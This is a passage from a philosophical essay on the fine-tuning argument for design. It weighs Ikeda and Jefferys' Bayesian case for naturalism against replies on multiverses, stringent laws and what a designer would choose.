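Ikeda and Jefferys themselves use life as evidence in one passage of the essay. They argue that if naturalism is true and life-friendly universes are rare, then the existence of life supports a multiverse, a collection of many universes with different constants. Let p be the probability that a single natural universe contains life. If there are m universes and each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one contains life is:

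1 − (1 − p)^m

If p is one in a million, the probability that at least one universe is life-friendly is about 0.63 for a million universes, nearly 1 for ten million, and 1 for an infinite number. Observing life then multiplies the odds of many universes against one by 1/p, which is a million here and larger if life-friendly universes are rarer.

Here the existence of life shifts the odds between two hypotheses, even though everyone comparing them already knew that life exists. If Ikeda and Jefferys held L fixed, as they do when comparing N with not-N, life would have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and the factor of 1/p would disappear. They could say that the two comparisons start from different background knowledge, but they give no reason for the difference. The step that gives 1/p for many universes also gives 200,000 for supernaturalism in the example above.

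The passage gives naturalists a better reply to the critics than holding L fixed. If naturalism allows for a multiverse, life may not be so improbable under it. Suppose that, given N, there is a 1 percent probability of infinitely many universes with varying constants. The probability that life exists somewhere is then at least 0.01. With P(L | not-N) still at 0.2, the life factor rises from 1/200,000 to at least 1/20.

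Palonen rejects this step too. L concerns our universe, but Ikeda and Jefferys get the factor of 1/p by replacing it with the weaker statement that some universe contains life. More universes make it more probable that life exists somewhere, but not that it exists in this one. Palonen follows the philosopher Roger White, who argues that we may not replace a stronger statement with a weaker one if doing so changes the result. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush object that nobody insists on "this planet" in the same way when explaining why the Earth is habitable. If White is right, the multiverse passage breaks the rule that Ikeda and Jefferys invoke against Ross, which is to use all relevant information.

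## Whether the need for precise constants counts as evidence, and what a designer would choose

Some defenders of design accept that everybody already knows L. Their evidence is the much later discovery that life needs precisely set constants, called S for "stringent" laws. Under "lax" laws, life could arise on most settings of the constants. The philosopher John Roberts proposed an argument of this kind in 2012. Boyce (2026) points out in *Sceptical theists can endorse the fine-tuning argument* that it follows the order in which people learned L and S. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to imagine not knowing that they exist.

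S is about how rare life-friendly settings are, while F is about whether our universe has one. S could be true even of a universe with no life.

### Whether S can be evidence

Ikeda and Jefferys leave S, the claim that P(F | N) is far below 1, out of their calculation. In their view, S describes a probability distribution, so it cannot appear inside a probability as L and F do. In their reply to Kwon, they add that Jefferys spent most of a year trying to get useful information out of S, without success.

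But people can be unsure about a probability and then learn it. Suppose a raffle organiser announces that his niece has won with her only ticket, and you then discover that he sold a million tickets rather than two. The number of tickets determines how probable an honest win was, but it is also an ordinary fact about the raffle, and learning it should make you much more suspicious. Similarly, S concerns what the equations of physics imply for other values of the constants, and physicists discovered it by working this out.

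Nygaard separates learning that the universe is life-friendly from learning that life-friendly laws are extremely improbable under naturalism. The theorem covers only the first. To show how the second might matter, Nygaard supposes that P(F | N) is exactly zero. No natural universe could then support life, so the existence of life would refute naturalism. If P(F | N) were instead very slightly above zero, the probability of naturalism given life might also be only very slightly above zero. Learning F could not reduce that probability further, but it would already be very low. Nygaard admits that this step from zero to a small number is hard to prove. It depends on how probable stringent laws and life are together if naturalism is false.

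### Combining S and F

An example with invented numbers shows how S and F can have opposite effects on the probability of N. Suppose that N and not-N are equally probable, and that stringent and lax laws are equally probable on each. Suppose also that the probability of life is one in a million under naturalism with stringent laws and 0.5 in the other three cases.

Given L alone, the odds of not-N to N are about 2 to 1, since life has a probability of 0.5 under not-N and about 0.25 under N. Learning S rules out the lax laws, which accounted for nearly all of the probability of life under N. The odds become 0.5 to 0.000001, or 500,000 to 1. Learning F then multiplies these odds by q, which must now be conditioned on S as well as L.

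The table gives the odds of not-N to N for two values of q. The last column changes a different assumption, so that the designer picks stringent laws only once in a million times.

| What we know | q = 0.5 | q = one in a million | Designer rarely picks stringent laws, q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| L and S | 500,000 to 1 | 500,000 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| L, S and F | 250,000 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |

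The last step favours naturalism in every column, as the theorem requires. In the first column this makes little difference, because S already counts so heavily against naturalism. In the second, F more than cancels the effect of S and leaves naturalism ahead. In the third, S itself counts against design. With these numbers, S is neutral if a designer who makes life would pick stringent laws about two times in a million, and it supports design if the designer would pick them more often.

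The possibility of a multiverse would also weaken the effect of S. If we keep the earlier 1 percent chance of infinitely many universes under naturalism and count life in any of them, the odds after S are only about 50 to 1.

### Weisberg and White

In 2010 Weisberg argued that the need for precise constants adds nothing to the case for design. A designer could make a universe whose constants need careful tuning, or one whose laws would produce life for most values of the constants. Without some assumption about the designer's preferences, we have no reason to expect the first. Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, quotes Weisberg's conclusion that a fine-tuned cosmology "seems no more likely given a designer than given not".

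White (2011), in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it*, replied that the assumptions Weisberg had already granted were enough to make fine-tuning relevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White's derivation depends on this inequality:

P(design | S) ≥ P(design | not-S)

In words, if we did not know that life exists, hearing that the laws are stringent would not count against a designer. To see how this helps, take the odds of design once we know both S and L:

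P(design | S, L) / P(no design | S, L) = [P(design | S) / P(no design | S)] × [P(L | design, S) / P(L | no design, S)]

The same equation holds with not-S in place of S. By White's inequality, the first ratio on the right is at least as large for stringent laws as for lax ones. The second ratio is larger for stringent laws if a designer would be equally likely to produce life under either kind, but life would arise by chance much less often under stringent ones. Given life, design is then more probable if the laws are stringent than if they are lax.

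Weisberg argued against the inequality in 2012. Defenders of design believe that a designer makes life more probable and that stringent laws make it less probable. Suppose they also treat every life-friendly possibility as equally probable, with or without a designer. They should then expect lax laws if there is a designer, because most life-friendly possibilities have lax laws. S, the claim that the laws are stringent, would therefore count against design for someone who did not know that life exists.

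Dorst and Dorst (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Divine Indifference*, trace the dispute to two ways of being indifferent about what a designer would do. To illustrate the difference, suppose there are two sets of laws, each with 1,000 possible settings of the constants. The lax laws produce life at 500 settings, and the stringent laws at only 1. Without a designer, all 2,000 combinations of laws and settings are equally probable, so the probability of stringent laws given life is 1/501.

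Weisberg's designer is certain to make a universe with life but is equally likely to choose any of the 501 such universes. The probability of stringent laws is again 1/501, so learning S does not change the odds of design. White's designer is equally likely to choose either set of laws and then adjusts the constants to allow life. The probability of stringent laws is then 1/2, so learning S multiplies the odds of design by about 250.

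Dorst and Dorst compare White's designer to a novelist who wants a hero to overcome a challenge. The novelist controls the whole story, so does not need to make the challenge easy. Its difficulty depends on what else the novelist wants from the book.

Bradley grants Weisberg's point for the sake of argument but argues that fine-tuning still matters because it makes life strong evidence for design. If every setting of the constants produced life, life would be certain with or without a designer and would support neither. If only a fraction x of the settings produces life, and a designer would ensure life, then the existence of life multiplies the odds of design by 1/x. In the small example, that factor is 1,000 under the stringent laws and 2 under the lax ones.

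This explains why people who argue from life care about fine-tuning, but Bradley's large factor can mislead. It makes design highly probable only if S has not already counted heavily against design. Suppose the odds of design start at even and the designer is the one Weisberg describes. Learning S first would cut the odds to about 1 to 250. Learning L would then multiply them by 1,000, to about 4 to 1, the same odds L would have given without S.

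### How much confidence White's assumption needs

Dorst and Dorst think that nobody should be sure which kind of indifference is right, and that this uncertainty favours White. They assume that about 1 in 10^53 settings would produce life, which they call an extremely generous estimate. Such stringent laws are vastly more probable on White's assumption than by chance. By their calculation, S therefore supports design for anyone who gives White's assumption a probability above 2 in 10^53, which is about the chance of getting 175 heads in a row from a fair coin. This holds whatever other views of the designer the person allows for.

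In their calculation, Dorst and Dorst average over several views of what a designer would do, but treat what we should expect without a designer as settled. If a minute probability for White's assumption matters, so does a minute probability that some natural process produces life under stringent laws. This is why the 1 percent chance of a multiverse cut the odds from 500,000:1 to 50:1. A tiny credence in White's designer is enough only if the credence in such natural processes is even smaller, or close to zero.

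Dorst and Dorst think the strength of S as evidence depends on what the designer and the laws are like. A God who intervenes to keep things on course could choose any laws, which favours White, but one who steps back after creation has to choose a universe that will produce life unaided, which favours Weisberg. If laws govern events, a designer might choose the laws first and fit the constants to them afterwards, but if laws are only patterns in events, there is no separate choice of laws to make.

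### Would a designer make life difficult?

Hans Halvorson, a philosopher who believes in a creator, thinks that S should count against design. In *Fine-Tuning Does Not Imply a Fine Tuner* (Nautilus, 2017), he argues that a benevolent God would want laws that made life overwhelmingly likely. Suppose aliens capture you and force you to play Russian roulette, and you survive. You might conclude that they wanted you to live, but then you discover that five of the six chambers held bullets. Halvorson thinks you should now conclude that your captors were hostile and you were lucky.

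That seems right for a revolver with six chambers, since a one-in-six outcome is not very surprising. But if the gun had a million chambers and only one was empty, luck would be a poor explanation, and you would start to wonder whether the aliens had arranged for the empty chamber to come up. Halvorson's captors decide only how many bullets to load, whereas a designer of the universe could also choose the constants. Barnes similarly replies that he picks whatever initial conditions he likes when he runs computer simulations of universes, and that God could do the same.

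An omnipotent designer would therefore have no practical reason to avoid stringent laws, and might even have reasons to prefer them. Boyce suggests that the most beautiful laws might need finely tuned constants, or that God might have wanted to leave a trace of deliberate design. These are only possibilities, but S counts against design only if a designer would almost always avoid stringent laws, and the revolver example does not show that. Even Halvorson does not call fine-tuning a disproof of God, because he doubts that we understand God well enough to predict what kind of universe God would make.

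### Would a designer use life-friendly laws?

The hypothesis of a designer who is happy with stringent laws still becomes less probable when we learn F if q is very small, as Ikeda and Jefferys think it is for a powerful and inscrutable deity. If life-friendly laws are rare, most of the universes where such a deity could sustain life are hostile ones, so we should expect to live in one of those. Ikeda and Jefferys give Paradise as an example of such a universe. An objector would have to limit the deity's power by saying it could not make a hostile universe, or claim to know its purposes by saying it would not.

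This reasoning depends on fine-tuning, even though Ikeda and Jefferys say elsewhere that fine-tuning is useless for inference. If most settings of the constants were life-friendly, choosing a setting blindly would not make q small.

The Paradise example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ikeda and Jefferys draw. A God who made Paradise might also make a universe like ours, and if we were equally likely to find ourselves in either, q would be 0.5. Not knowing a deity's purposes doesn't make q tiny either. Since q is an average over possible designers, it cannot be lower than the probability, given L and S, that the designer puts life only in life-friendly universes. Someone who sets that probability at 1 percent must set q to at least 0.01, which leaves the odds in the first example at 5,000 to 1 or higher. To get a q of one in a million, Ikeda and Jefferys have to assume something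 close to Weisberg's indifference, where the deity is equally likely to choose any universe in which it could sustain life.

Other philosophers give reasons to expect a designer to make physical creatures. Collins argues that a perfectly good God would have reason to create embodied conscious agents, because they add moral and aesthetic value to the world and can have relationships with God and one another. Swinburne points to goods that bodies make possible. Donahue, in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, rejects this argument, arguing that life without bodies might allow the same goods. Donahue concedes that nobody can say how likely God would be to make physical life in particular.

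Donahue tries to get around this by treating the laws that link minds to matter as background, since neither theism nor naturalism predicts them. If those laws require something like a brain, a God who wants conscious agents in the physical universe has to make bodies, and Donahue infers that such a God has to make a fine-tuned universe. But this does not follow if God can keep bodies alive under laws hostile to life, which is the possibility Ikeda and Jefferys rely on. The value of conscious life gives a designer a reason to want L, but it has little bearing on q, because the creatures would be just as valuable in a universe where a miracle kept them alive.

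### Whether anyone can predict a designer

Sober doubts that we can assign any of these probabilities. Our knowledge of designers comes from human beings, and he thinks that the less a supposed designer resembles us, the less we can say about what it would do. The philosopher Jan Narveson adds that theists cannot both confidently predict that God would create life and say that God's ways are mysterious when asked about suffering.

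If Sober is right, the argument from S fails, and so does Ikeda and Jefferys's claim that F supports naturalism "overwhelmingly" against an inscrutable deity. Their theorem still holds because it requires only that q be at most 1. They seem to recognise the difference, since they advise readers to take the theological part of the essay with "large grains of salt".

Donahue answers that if we were completely sceptical about what a designer would do, we would have to reject even seemingly obvious evidence of design. If the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, a statement of Christian belief, hardly anyone would object that we cannot know how likely God was to do that. Donahue adds that this defeats only blanket scepticism and does not show that God would be likely to make a universe with life.

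Barnes tries to set a minimum for the probability that a designer would make a life-permitting universe. If a designer has n comparably plausible reasons for making a universe, and one of them is to make physical life, that probability is at least about 1/n. Barnes puts the probability of a life-permitting universe under naturalism at about 1 in 10^136, and doubts that a designer would have anything like 10^136 such reasons. Donahue replies that there are infinitely many possible reasons. For example, a designer might want a universe with exactly three electrons, or one with a cosmological constant just outside the range that permits life.

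Life therefore has to stand out from the other possible aims, and Donahue thinks it does because it has objective value, which three electrons do not. Even people who doubt that anything has objective value can use this argument, as long as they are not certain that nothing does. Suppose they give objective value a probability of one in a billion and think that, if it exists, a designer would make life one time in a billion. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10^18, which is still enormously larger than 1 in 10^136. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks a designer would be unlikely to make life, but it does not answer Sober, who denies that we have grounds for assigning even the second one-in-a-billion probability.

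Boyce tries to do without such predictions. His argument is for sceptical theists, who respond to the problem of evil by denying that we can work out what reasons God might have, and so cannot easily say that a good God would want life. Boyce therefore adds human history to the background information, including the many reports of what people took to be divine revelation. Many of these reports imply that God meant to create a universe with life. Even an atheist could accept that, if there were a God, one of the major religions might well be right about this.

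Boyce then argues that S is very improbable given naturalism and life. He puts the probability of life under naturalism and stringent laws at 10^-60 or less. He also argues that the overall probability of life under naturalism is at least 10^-40, because before the physics was known it was reasonable to give some small probability to laws under which life arises fairly easily. Dividing the first number by the second gives S a probability of at most 10^-20. Under theism S is much less surprising, since an omnipotent God can meet strict requirements as easily as loose ones.

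Boyce's appeal to revelation replaces one prediction about God, but he still needs two others. He has to assume that God would not strongly prefer lax laws, which is close to White's assumption, and that God intended a universe whose laws permit life. Reports of revelation support the second assumption less clearly than they support an intention to create living things. In Genesis God makes plants, animals and people, but the story leaves open whether the laws of nature could have produced them without him.
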